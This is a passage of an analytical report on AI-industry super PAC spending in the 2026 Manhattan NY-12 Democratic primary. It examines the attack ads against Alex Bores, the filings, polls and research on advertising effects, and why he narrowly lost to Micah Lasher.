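Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in many AI companies, so it benefits from light, uniform regulation. Conway also invests in technology companies, and Perplexity sells AI products. Leading the Future told Janssen that it wanted a national AI framework that "serves workers, families, and the country", and that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong". In 2025 its two leaders, Moffatt and Vlasto, told the Wall Street Journal that they faced a "vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and create a patchwork of rules.

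The Brockmans' interest is mainly in OpenAI. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment when Fortune (2025) reported the network's launch, so the filings are the best evidence of its role. The filings list the couple's $25 million as personal gifts and show no donation from OpenAI. Calling Leading the Future an OpenAI super PAC, or the race a contest between OpenAI and Anthropic, therefore goes beyond the record. OpenAI praised the RAISE Act after Hochul signed it. But Brockman is OpenAI's president, and he benefits from a law that costs the company less.

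Anthropic, by contrast, gave money as a company. Critics have suggested that it promotes policies that would help its business, according to Citation Needed. A law requiring safety plans would cost little for a large company that already publishes them, but it might cost its rivals more. That argument is weaker for the RAISE Act than for AI regulation in general, because the law puts the same duties on Anthropic as on OpenAI and almost none on small companies. Anthropic might also benefit from having friends in Congress if Congress writes a national law.

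Public First Action says it wants federal AI rules, but doesn't want them to override state laws until they are strong enough. Many of the Anthropic employees who donated probably care about AI safety, but they may also own shares in the company.

The teachers' and professors' unions behind Guardrails Alliance represent people whose work AI is likely to change. The group expected the industry to outspend it, and wanted to tell voters who already disliked AI where the industry's money was going.

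Adam Kovacevich, the founder of Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that both networks were trying to send a signal to other politicians. He said Leading the Future was warning that it would target anyone who pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input, and Public First Action was promising to support those who did. This is plausible, although Kovacevich was not neutral, since his group had signed the joint letter against the RAISE Act in May 2025. Alyssa Cass, a strategist for Bores, made a similar but stronger claim, telling Janssen that the industry wanted members of Congress to believe that regulating it would bring "complete political destruction".

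Leading the Future claimed that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war, but the dates don't support that for this race. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, named Bores as its target in November and was advertising against him in December. Anthropic made its $20 million gift the following February. The claim makes more sense if it refers to AI politics in general. Kovacevich argued that Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws, and said that without that support "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily".

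### What the filings leave out

Non-profits are the main gap in the public record of money on both sides. Build American AI keeps its donors private and can run advertisements about AI policy that never appear in the FEC's records of independent expenditures. Leading the Future gave it $500,000 on 9 October 2025. The filing lists $5 million only for Think Big and American Mission, though NOTUS's wording could suggest that Build American AI received that amount.

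Public First Action, which provided about three-quarters of the money that Jobs and Democracy PAC raised, also has mostly unknown donors, apart from Anthropic. Think Big's money is easier to trace because nearly all of it came from Conway or from Leading the Future, whose donors are on record. Leading the Future's complaint about dark money was therefore reasonable, although its own network has some too.

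The filings also contain little detail about where the money went. In May, Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) announced a complaint alleging that Think Big and American Mission had used shell companies to hide what they were really paying for and whom they were paying. This is an allegation, not a finding by the FEC. Think Big's notices from February and June both list Lantern Production Consultants, with an address in Sparks, Nevada, as the recipient of money for advertisements against Bores. They do not show which firms made the advertisements or how much of the money went to television stations.

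Public First didn't report its June donors until 15 July, three weeks after the 23 June primary, so voters couldn't have looked up who gave the $2.4 million it received between 8 and 11 June.

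## What the advertisements about Bores said

Think Big's advertisements against Bores were about the RAISE Act in December 2025, his former job at Palantir from January 2026, and the AI money supporting him by June. His allies' advertisements were mostly about the people paying for the attacks.

### The ad about the RAISE Act

The first ad came out in the second week of December, while Hochul and the sponsors were still negotiating the bill. It ran for 42 seconds, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), a magazine feature. Over ominous music, the narrator said the bill would produce "a chaotic patchwork of state rules", stifle new technology, put New Yorkers out of work and leave the public no safer. Bores's grim face appeared over a picture of the state capitol.

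The ad also attacked Bores over the people he associated with. It showed a New York Times article reporting that "proponents of effective altruism" had attended the fundraiser for Hochul that he co-hosted. Effective altruism is a movement that uses data to decide how charity can do the most good, and some of its members fear that advanced AI could threaten humanity. The ad then showed a picture of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder and former donor to the movement who is in prison for fraud. The narrator asked whether he and Bores were "really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids".

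Bankman-Fried was arrested in December 2022, before Bores had taken his seat in the Assembly, so Bankman-Fried could hardly have had a part in the RAISE Act. Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, said the ad was meant to present Bores as an "outlier" and part of a "doomer" ecosystem. The "doomer" label had some basis, since donors affiliated with AI safety groups gave Bores about $420,000 in the last quarter of 2025. The "outlier" label is harder to defend, because nearly every state senator had voted for the bill.

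### The ads about Palantir

Think Big's second ad, a 30-second spot, began running on television and online six weeks later, in late January 2026. The narrator said Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE, enabling ICE, and powering their deportations", according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). *How Palantir and AI money is shaping the midterms* (Wright, 2026) quoted more lines from the same ad or a close variant. Over an image of Bores's LinkedIn page, the narrator said he was "running from his past, while ICE is in our communities", and added, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech. Manhattan is smarter than that."

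Federal agents had recently killed two people in Minneapolis, and most of the candidates, including Bores, wanted to abolish ICE.

City & State's *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026) had examined his years at Palantir shortly before the ad ran. It quoted the Arc of Justice, a civil rights group, which objected to sending people to Washington if their careers were "deeply embedded in the very machinery" behind ICE. The group's president didn't answer when City & State asked whether he was working with a rival candidate or a PAC.

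In early February, Leading the Future posted a video on social media pointing out that Palantir employees were donating to Bores. By Bores's own count, which excluded former employees, they gave $15,200 of the $1.2 million he raised on his first day as a candidate, a little over 1%.

### What Bores did at Palantir

Bores joined Palantir as a data scientist in November 2014. When he left in March 2019, he was one of a few people leading its work for the federal government. He says he never worked on the ICE contract and his contracts were with agencies such as the Department of Justice and Veterans Affairs. His campaign says he turned down a government request to add immigration work to a Justice Department contract. It also says a database system he helped patent in 2018 read loan data from big banks for that department and had no use in Palantir's work for ICE.

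No published evidence contradicts the denials, but they come from Bores and his campaign, and Palantir didn't respond to Wright's requests for comment. The figure for his pay is plausible for more than four years at a technology company, but the ad attributed all of it to work for ICE.

Bores's account of why he left Palantir is broadly consistent, though some dates fit it awkwardly. In 2022 he said he had quit when Palantir decided to renew its ICE contract without the safeguards he was recommending, but ICE renewed the contract in August 2019, five months after he left. His spokesperson, Alyssa Cass, said he had thought the renewal likely and made plans to leave once it was clear that Palantir would let ICE use its software for deportations.

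Early in Trump's first term, Palantir said it worked only with the ICE division that dealt mainly with terrorism and trafficking, not with the one that carried out deportations. In 2017 the Intercept, a news site, reported that the deportation division was using Palantir's software too. Bores stayed until 2019 and left after finding a job at a company that sold anti-money-laundering software to banks. Cass said Bores gave up an offer of stock options and refused to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The only objections Bores has described raising inside the company were in conversations with colleagues, and he disputes the conflicting accounts of his departure that Bloomberg News reported.

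Think Big said that Bores had built an ICE contractor's software himself, which nobody has shown. It could have said accurately that he held a senior job at the contractor and stayed there after reporters had linked the software to deportations. That would have been damaging enough in a Manhattan primary.

Two current and three former Palantir employees told Fast Company they saw the campaign as opportunistic, according to Briefly's *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores*. Some of them thought the ads misrepresented Bores's record. Others said Palantir had changed its approach to ICE since he left, which weakens the ads' claim that ICE "is powered" by his technology.

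### The cease-and-desist letter

Over the weekend after the Palantir ad began, Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of "false and defamatory statements". It also wrote to the television stations. Stations must carry a federal candidate's own ads uncensored but can refuse a super PAC's, so such a letter can sometimes get an ad taken off the air. The campaign complained that Think Big had bought the airtime too late on Friday for stations to pull the ad before Monday. City & State reported that it was unclear whether any station would pull it.

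Vlasto didn't withdraw the claim. He accused Bores of hypocrisy and demanded that he disclose what he had worked on at Palantir, what he had earned, and whether ICE had used any of his work. The ad had already stated as fact that ICE had. Vlasto may only have been trying to keep the subject in the news, but the demand makes it look as though Think Big had no proof when it bought the airtime.

The letter had no visible effect on the spending. Think Big had reported spending $326,000 on the ad by that Monday and $1 million by 12 February, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026).

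Bores in turn accused the backers of Leading the Future, who included Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale, of hypocrisy. He said they had profited from the ICE contract and "are now using those funds to lie to New Yorkers". Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had donated to American Mission, the network's Republican arm, and not to Think Big. The election filings are consistent with that, so Lonsdale's money probably didn't pay for the ad. He had still helped to launch the network, which was attacking Bores for having worked at Palantir.

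### The ads supporting Bores

Bores and his allies were using the attack as a selling point before Think Big had bought any ads. On 17 November, the day Leading the Future named him as its target, The Tech Oversight Project (2025) issued a press release with a headline claiming the attacks would "bolster" his reputation. Bores said the same day that he simply forwarded Leading the Future's threats to his constituents.

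Public First's super PAC released its first ad defending Bores in February, days after Anthropic announced its donation. "Right-wing billionaires think they can buy this congressional seat," the narrator said, adding that they had targeted Bores "because he's the only one who's stood up to them before". That was an exaggeration. Bores wrote the RAISE Act, but Micah Lasher co-sponsored it.

Izaguirre (2026) reported in *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway's ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist* that three of the five commercials in one break of a televised debate on 4 June were about Bores. Two of the three supported him. In one of these, a robotic voice played the part of an AI super PAC that Trump's biggest donors were paying to "destroy Alex Bores". The other presented him as a champion of the working class.

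Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC backed by teachers' and professors' unions, followed on 18 June with two videos. According to Wimbish, the narrator of one said that "AI oligarchs and one of Trump's biggest donors" were spending millions to buy the seat, and ended with "Let's send them a message". In an article published a week before the vote, *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, Bores called the spending "in its way, a credential".

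These ads focused on the donors' wealth and ties to Trump, and none of the lines that reporters quoted from them explains what the RAISE Act requires. Think Big had similarly linked Bores to ICE, so both sides were telling Manhattan Democrats that the other was on Trump's side.

### Bores as Anthropic's candidate

The third ad about Bores in the debate break came from Think Big, and its narrator claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. Vlasto made the same argument more specifically in an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2026), saying that Anthropic, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions to send Bores to Congress.

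Bores's rivals made similar criticisms. At the debate, Lasher said Bores was telling voters "half the story" by talking about the AI company that opposed him and leaving out Anthropic and a "crypto billionaire", meaning Chris Larsen of Ripple. Jack Schlossberg told Bores he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores answered that the race was "one ideology versus another" rather than a contest between companies.

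The charge had a factual basis, because Anthropic and its employees did pay for much of the advertising that supported him. But that advertising can't have bought his position on AI, since he introduced the RAISE Act almost a year before Public First's first ad for him. Larsen said he got involved because of threats, which he blamed on OpenAI, to "make examples" of candidates who wanted regulation. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, said the group had raised $30 million from non-profit organisations before Anthropic gave anything. Voters could still reasonably have wondered whether Bores would be able to oppose Anthropic in Congress.

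Bores also complained during the debate about the "incessant text and mailers and TV ads" meant to demonise him. He didn't quote any of the texts or mailers, or say who sent them.

### Why the subject changed

Vlasto openly explained the shift to ads about Palantir. "In a Democratic primary, that's going to be a potent issue," he said in the magazine feature, and he added that his group would "run the campaign that's most effective". He didn't say that the ad about the RAISE Act had failed.

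"I'm sure they won't come after me on AI," Bores said before any ads appeared, "because they're in the wrong." He pointed to polls showing broad support for AI safety rules. The first ad did attack him on AI, but the next one did not.

Polling gives his explanation some support. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of Americans favoured AI safety even if it meant slower development, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. The poll was national, though, and people can favour safety in general while disliking a particular law. His rivals' positions are perhaps better evidence. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and Schlossberg had called it "watered down", according to Gizmodo's *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground*. A voter persuaded by Think Big that state AI laws were a mistake would have had little reason to move from Bores to either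 of them. The Palantir ad gave voters a reason to reject Bores that didn't apply to his rivals.

Leading the Future also became more careful in describing its position. In June it insisted that it did not oppose regulation. After the primary, Vlasto said it would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). These statements suggest that the group doubted opposition to AI rules was popular.

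But unpopularity isn't the only explanation. Another super PAC, New Engagement PAC, attacked Brad Lander in a neighbouring district for keeping New York City's money invested in Palantir, so the company's name was useful for attacking a candidate in a Democratic primary, whatever the candidate thought about AI. Leading the Future also avoided the subject in Texas. Its ad for a Republican there, Chris Gober, came out at the same time as its first one against Bores and promised only to promote "American technology investment here in Texas". Gober had little record on AI to advertise, but the network seems to have been willing to campaign on whatever suited the district.

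The RAISE Act was also a less useful target by late January because, according to Newsday, Leading the Future had accepted the weakened version. Repeating the first ad would have meant attacking a law that the industry had mostly stopped fighting. This explains why Think Big dropped the subject, but not why it chose Palantir instead.

Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group that favours AI safety rules, thought the two ads were designed to work together. He thought the first showed other politicians what would anger Leading the Future, and the second showed them how much it could hurt them. He said the goal was "not actually to kill Alex's race" but to scare legislators elsewhere. Vlasto's remarks about running the most effective campaign are consistent with this, because the warning would be stronger if Bores lost.

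By mid-February, Think Big had spent about eight times as much on the Palantir ad as on the one about the RAISE Act, which shows that it trusted the Palantir message more. It isn't clear from the ads whether that message worked. Voters could also have learned about Palantir from news coverage, and they heard the Anthropic charge directly from Lasher and Schlossberg, so a voter who cited either as a reason for rejecting Bores may not have got it from an ad.

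Izaguirre wrote in early June that the spending seemed to have raised Bores's profile without damaging him. Nu Wexler, a communications consultant who has worked for Google and Facebook, agreed that being named as a target had made Bores stand out from the other candidates, but thought it would hurt him overall if he then lost because of millions of dollars in ads.

The best-documented attack ads account for roughly a sixth of Think Big's total spending. The group spent most heavily in June, when debate viewers heard the line "bought and sold."

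## What the primary result shows about the spending

Bores lost by 4,303 votes. The final count for the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 put Micah Lasher four points ahead of him.

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Micah Lasher | 41,940 | 38.9% |
| Alex Bores | 37,637 | 34.9% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 11,719 | 10.9% |
| Nina Schwalbe, a public health specialist | 7,819 | 7.2% |
| George Conway | 6,588 | 6.1% |
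| Three others and write-ins | 2,187 | 2.0% |

The gap was almost the same on election night, when PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026) gave Lasher 39.04% and Bores 35.01% with 94% of scanners reporting. In all, 107,890 people voted in the primary, which was open only to registered Democrats. The contested Democratic primary in the 17th district, north of the city, drew 46,948 voters that day, though that district has far fewer Democrats. Outside groups spent about $360 for each vote cast in the 12th. The race was the second most expensive House primary on record, according to the advertising tracker AdImpact, cited in the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

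If 2,152 of Lasher's voters (2% of everyone who voted) had chosen Bores instead, Bores would have won by one vote. If Lasher had kept all his voters, Bores would have needed 4,304 more votes from the other candidates' supporters or from people who didn't vote. The attack ads therefore decided the race if they lost Bores between two and four points, after allowing for everything that helped him.

### The polls

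The earliest known public polls date from February 2026, two months after Think Big's first ad. Many of the clients who paid for polls had an interest in the race. Leading the Future commissioned one from Schoen Cooperman Research, according to West Side Spirit's *Undecided Voters Hold Key in Crowded Race for Nadler Seat in Congress*. An earlier poll by the firm was probably also for Leading the Future. Conway's campaign commissioned the poll described in GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026).

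Public Policy Polling's *New York CD 12 Survey Results* (2026) names no client, but Briefly's *2 Front Runners Emerge In Race To Represent UES In Congress* attributes a poll with the same percentages to Dream NYC, which later spent money supporting Bores. Hart Research Associates' *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026) also names no client, but its questions about messages voters had received covered only Bores, so whoever paid for it was probably interested in him.

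The remaining clients had less obvious reasons to favour anyone. Honan wrote *Polling Results* (2026) for the Grand Penn Community Alliance, which also wanted to know what voters thought about rebuilding Penn Station. Emerson College Polling's *New York City 2026 Congressional Polling* (2026) covered three districts for the television station PIX11. Siena Research Institute's *Special AARP New York/Siena NY-12 Poll* (2026) covered only voters aged 50 and over, for AARP, the lobby group for older Americans.

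All figures for candidates are percentages.

| Dates in 2026 | Pollster | Client | Voters | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4–9 February | Schoen Cooperman | Probably Leading the Future | 300 | 9 | 8 | 23 | 16 | 33 |
| 22–25 February | Schoen Cooperman | Leading the Future | 300 | 11 | 6 | 23 | 13 | 36 |
| 26–27 February | Public Policy Polling | Dream NYC | 608 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 13 | 30 |
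| 25 February–2 March | GQR | Conway's campaign | 500 | 11 | 11 | 25 | 16 | 33 |
| 9–13 March | Hart Research Associates | Unclear | 404 | 19 | 14 | 22 | 10 | 28 |
| 16–22 April | Honan | Grand Penn Community Alliance | 300 | 19 | 28 | 20 | 9 | 23 |
| 6–9 May | Hart Research | Unclear | 400 | 21 | 20 | 17 | 10 | 28 |
| 11–15 May | Tavern Research | Unclear | 910 | 20 | 16 | 17 | 9 | 28 |
| 12–14 May | GQR | Unclear | 500 | 26 | 23 | 14 | 17 | Not given |
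| 16–17 May | Emerson College Polling | PIX11 | 425 | 20 | 22 | 11 | 10 | 32 |
| Published 11 June | Siena Research Institute | AARP | 416, aged 50 and over | 21 | 32 | 9 | 13 | 21 |

In late February, two polls for clients who wanted Bores to lose put his support at 11%, and one for a group that supported him put it at 20%. The nine-point gap is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. Some of it can be explained by the candidate lists rather than bias. Leading the Future's pollster also offered voters several candidates who later dropped out, as West Side Spirit (2026) noted, while Public Policy Polling offered only four names. GQR gave voters no information about the candidates beforehand, so its poll mostly measured name recognition, according to City & State's *Heard Around Town* (2026).

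The polls are too inconsistent to show when any candidate gained or lost ground in the spring, but by mid-May they consistently showed Bores and Lasher close. Across the four May polls, Bores averaged about 22% and Lasher about 20%. Rogelberg wrote after the primary that Lasher had been expected to win, but these polls show little sign of that.

### Was Bores in single digits?

Nathan Calvin, Encode AI's general counsel, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash then lifted him "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Calvin advocates AI safety rules, so he had a reason to prefer this account.

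He was right about the margin. His claim about single digits is harder to check, because only one public poll, Schoen Cooperman's from early February, had Bores below 10%. By then Leading the Future had been targeting Bores for eleven weeks and Think Big was spending heavily on the Palantir ad, so the poll measured his support after the campaign against him had begun.

Calvin may have seen private polls from the autumn, and a low figure for Bores would be unsurprising for a state legislator running against a Kennedy. But it wouldn't show that the attacks raised his support. The same February poll had Lasher at 8%, and a second one two weeks later had him at 6%. No AI group attacked Lasher, and he finished with 39%. Little-known candidates often gain a lot of support during a primary if they have money and endorsements, and Bores had both.

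He also had some of the money, including the $1.2 million from his first day as a candidate, before anyone attacked him.

### How much advertising can change

Academic research gives a rough idea of how many votes an ad campaign can move. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) combined 49 field experiments. In a typical experiment, a campaign contacted randomly chosen voters by mail, by phone or at the door, and researchers compared their votes with those of a group it had not contacted. In general elections, the average effect on people's choice of candidate was about zero.

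That result doesn't carry over to the Manhattan race. Most voters in a general election already know which party they prefer, so a leaflet is unlikely to change their vote, but in a primary all the candidates belong to the same party. Kalla and Broockman treated primaries and ballot measures separately for that reason, and found that contact could change votes in those contests.

Most of these experiments tested mail, calls and visits. Television is harder to randomise, but Gerber, Gimpel, Green and colleagues did it in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011). The Texas governor's re-election campaign let them randomise the start date and volume of about $2 million of advertising across media markets. The ads strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effect faded within a week or so.

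Later studies give reason to expect modest effects. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (2020) tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people. Watching an ad once changed vote choice by less than one percentage point on average, and attack ads did about as well as positive ones. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw's *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022) compared neighboring counties in different television markets and found larger effects in lower-profile races than in presidential ones. It measured each side's advantage in the number of ads aired, which is useful for thinking about a race where both sides advertise.

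None of this research covers a House primary with $39 million in outside spending, so applying it takes some guesswork. A one-sided campaign of $8 million, with about half of it spent in the closing weeks, could plausibly set a little-known primary candidate back two to four points, but ten would be surprising. The attack on Bores was big enough to matter by that standard, but it was far from one-sided.

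### Whether the attack ads beat him

NOTUS counted the result among Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. A Public Policy Polling survey is decent evidence that voters noticed the attacks. A month after the Palantir ad began, 55% of voters had seen, heard or read "a lot" or "some" about Bores lately. The pollster then asked, apparently only of those who had heard something, whether it had been positive or negative, and 56% said mostly negative and 9% mostly positive.

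More voters in the same poll also had an unfavourable opinion of Bores (19%) than of Lasher (9%), while 25% had a favourable opinion of each. Hart found a similar pattern two weeks later, with 17% negative about Bores and 6% about Lasher. Neither poll has a baseline from before the ads, so some of the difference could have existed already. Bores had been in the Assembly two years longer than Lasher, and City & State had written about his years at Palantir before Think Big did.

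Age made a large difference:

- Among voters aged 18 to 45, 40% had a favourable opinion of Bores and 10% an unfavourable one.
- Among those over 65, only 15% were favourable and 26% unfavourable.

By June, Lasher led Bores by 32% to 21% among voters aged 50 and over, according to AARP's *2026 Midterm Election Poll New York CD12 Annotated Questionnaire* (2026). Older people watch more television, so this lead is consistent with the attack ads working, but also with older Manhattan Democrats preferring a candidate with long experience in party politics. The polls can't separate the two explanations.

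The attack ads are hard to blame, mainly because Bores's allies spent more than twice as much as Think Big, most of it after 4 June. If the effects of ads fade as quickly as they did in Texas, the last weeks mattered most, and Bores then had an advantage of more than three to one in AI money.

But Lasher had Bloomberg's $10 million, so outside spending was roughly even between the two leading candidates. About $19 million helped Bores against Lasher and about $18 million helped Lasher against Bores, leaving aside about $2 million in reported attacks on Lasher for which the evidence is weak. Think Big's $8 million may still have been decisive, since without it Bores would have been far ahead on spending.

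Equal sums needn't have equal effects. Voters who had already seen several ads for Bores probably learned little from the next one, and his rivals used the support against him. Some candidates also gained very little from their spending. Conway's own campaign had spent $5.7 million by 3 June, about three times as much as Bores's, but he came fifth.

### Whether the attacks made him a contender

Some polling suggests that Leading the Future helped Bores by making him better known. In Hart's March survey, 46% of voters didn't know Bores's name or weren't sure about him, compared with 57% for Lasher. Public Policy Polling also found a gap of about ten points. Among voters familiar with all four main candidates, Bores led Lasher by 38% to 24%, though he trailed Schlossberg in the full sample.

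That last comparison is weaker than it looks. People who can recognise four congressional candidates in March follow politics closely, and they may have liked Bores for reasons unrelated to the attacks. Other voters might not have made the same choice once they learned more.

The order in which the money arrived is the stronger evidence. According to *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (Moore, 2026), an NPR report, Think Big's campaign prompted Larsen and groups linked to Anthropic to spend in support of Bores. Without the attack, they would probably have spent much less than $19 million. Some of his allies might have supported him anyway, since Public First existed to help candidates like him.

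So the people who say the money beat Bores and the people who say it nearly elected him may both be right, because they are imagining different alternatives. If Think Big had stayed out and Bores's allies had still spent $19 million, he would probably have done better and might have won. If Think Big's absence had kept most of those allies out too, he would have faced Lasher and Bloomberg's $10 million with much less money and publicity, and could easily have done worse than 35%.

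Calvin's argument is about the second of these alternatives, and it's plausible there. Bores led or tied in most May polls, which came after the early attacks but before most of the spending on either side. Over the next five weeks, though, he gained about 13 points from his May average and Lasher gained almost 19. The publicity may have helped Bores earlier, but it didn't win him enough late deciders.

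Moore thought it was unclear whether the attention had helped or hurt Bores's chances. In his statement after the defeat, Bores blamed the industry but also claimed a kind of success, saying that its backers had "learned just how ready people are to push back". He put their spending at more than $10 million, about $2 million more than the filings show.

### Nadler, Bloomberg and the West Side

Lasher had advantages that did not depend on AI money. He had worked for Nadler, Bloomberg and Hochul, and all three endorsed him. Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D)* (2026) dates Nadler's endorsement to 9 February and quotes City & State's description of Lasher as Nadler's "heir apparent". Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) reported that he campaigned as the most experienced candidate in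 the race. He also campaigned on issues such as housing and affordability.

The district joins the Upper West Side, which Lasher represented in the Assembly, and the Upper East Side, which Bores represented. West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* called it predictable that the race came down to the two of them. Nadler had the same West Side base when he beat Carolyn Maloney, the East Side's congresswoman, after redistricting put them in one district in 2022. Maloney endorsed Bores, and several large unions backed him, including the city's teachers' union.

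Lasher won the Upper West Side comfortably. He also won many precincts on the Upper East Side, where Bores had been the favourite. Bores did best in younger areas such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards. Bores should have won more of his own neighbourhood if local loyalty alone had decided the race. His weakness there fits the age gap in the polls, which could reflect the attack ads, Nadler's endorsement, Bloomberg's advertising or a mixture of these.

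Nadler's support can't be the whole explanation either. On the same night in the neighbouring 7th district, Claire Valdez, a democratic socialist, beat the preferred successor of Representative Nydia Velázquez, who was also retiring. Moore's report shows that two sitting members of Congress in the city lost as well. The mayor, Zohran Mamdani, endorsed the winners in those three districts but nobody in the 12th, so Lasher faced no challenger with his support.

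Bloomberg's money probably mattered more than his endorsement. In March, more than half of the voters in Hart's poll had no opinion of Lasher, and very few disliked him. A candidate in that position has the most to gain from advertising, because it can tell voters something new. The polls can't show how much he gained. Honan had him leading by eight points in April, before Bloomberg's second $5 million. Two of the four May polls then put him behind Bores again, and a third had him a point behind Schlossberg.

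AI policy may have mattered less to voters than to donors. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg he wasn't convinced it was a top priority for voters. She also cited a national survey by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen faster than any other. Manhattan Democrats may care about AI more than the country does, especially after months of ads, but probably not enough to rank it above the cost of housing.

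### A winner who supported the same law

Whatever decided the race, voters didn't reject the RAISE Act. Lasher co-sponsored it and, according to Axios, also supports a moratorium on building data centres. Schlossberg complained that the act was too weak. Together, Lasher, Bores and Schlossberg won 85% of the vote. During the campaign, Bores couldn't name a single policy on which he and Lasher disagreed.

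In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies that had taken an interest in the race, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future had endorsed none of Bores's rivals, possibly because, as Gizmodo suggested, the main ones also favoured regulation. If it aimed to elect a member of Congress who would oppose laws like New York's, it failed.

The result did keep out the candidate most likely to lead on AI. Bores had made federal AI rules central to his campaign, while Lasher is more likely to support AI bills than to write them. Kovacevich thought Public First had wanted to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion", and had fallen short. A group that feared such a champion could reasonably count Bores's defeat as a gain, even with Lasher in the seat. The defeat would be a bigger gain if the aim was to warn other legislators.

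Leading the Future didn't claim credit for Bores's loss when Axios asked about it. Calvin read this as an admission: "I think they know they were not responsible for it." But the group had other reasons to stay quiet, since AI companies were already unpopular and boasting would have drawn attention to how close Bores came and to the winner's views on AI.

### What one race can't settle

Eight candidates were on the primary ballot, so seven would have lost whatever Leading the Future did. Bores's loss is therefore weak evidence of the super PAC's power, though the narrow margin makes it more interesting than a heavy defeat would have been.

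No similar race shows what would have happened without the AI money. Kovacevich called New York's the only election so far in which both sides of the industry had fought over the same seat. The method that Sides and colleagues used doesn't work here either, because the whole district is in one television market. Every neighbourhood was exposed to the same broadcasts, so comparing precincts can show who supported Bores but not how people would have voted if they had seen fewer ads.

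Without a comparison, the timing of the spending can't show what effect it had. Both sides spent most heavily in June, when undecided voters would have been making up their minds anyway, and no public poll of the whole district was taken that month. Lasher's gain between mid-May and the vote could have come from Bloomberg's ads, Think Big's ads, two televised debates or older voters choosing late.

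The campaigns and super PACs may have better private evidence. They probably polled the district through June, and anyone who sent mail could have left out some voters at random, then used voter files and follow-up surveys to compare them with the voters who were sent it. Neither Leading the Future nor Public First is known to have published such a test.

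## How other legislators responded

When Leading the Future named Bores as a target in November 2025, it also promised to "aggressively oppose policymakers and candidates in states across the country" who it thought were playing politics with America's lead in AI, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Its mission statement, quoted in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), says the network will oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China get ahead in AI, "and those who support that agenda". Any legislator thinking of copying the RAISE Act could reasonably have expected to be opposed too.

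Bores described the aim more strongly, writing in June 2026 that the network's founders had "said publicly" that they wanted to "make an example" of him so that no politician would try to regulate AI again. He didn't say where they had said this. Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025), a copy of a CNBC report, quotes the November announcement at length, but the phrase isn't in those extracts. In the announcement, Moffatt and Vlasto called the RAISE Act "a clear example" of the state laws they opposed. They may have used Bores's phrase on another occasion.

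A promise to oppose everyone who does the same thing is a warning, however the network phrased it. Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed and runs the spending tracker Tech Influence Watch, told WYSU that one junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law over the next couple of years, so she thought a major purpose of the super PACs was to send a message to other candidates. She was talking about both networks, and expected whichever side won to use its victories as a threat.

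Whether Leading the Future frightened anyone is harder to establish than whether it meant to.

### How an unspent threat can work

A group with money can influence politicians without spending anything on their races. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how this might happen, to explain why industries seem to get so much in return for small contributions. US government support for sugar, for example, was worth more than $1 billion to producers in 1998, but the industry's political action committees gave only $2.8 million over that two-year election cycle.

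In the model, two candidates compete for a seat, and an interest group wants a policy that voters dislike. The group goes first and announces how much it will give each candidate, depending on what both of them promise. The candidates then decide how far to support the policy. Candidate A wins if

b + ε + W(τA) − W(τB) + mA − mB > 0

Here b is the voters' average preference for A, and ε is a random shock to it. τ measures how much a candidate supports the group's policy. W(τ) is the voters' reaction, which is zero if the candidate offers no support and gets worse as support grows. Each candidate's campaign spending is m.

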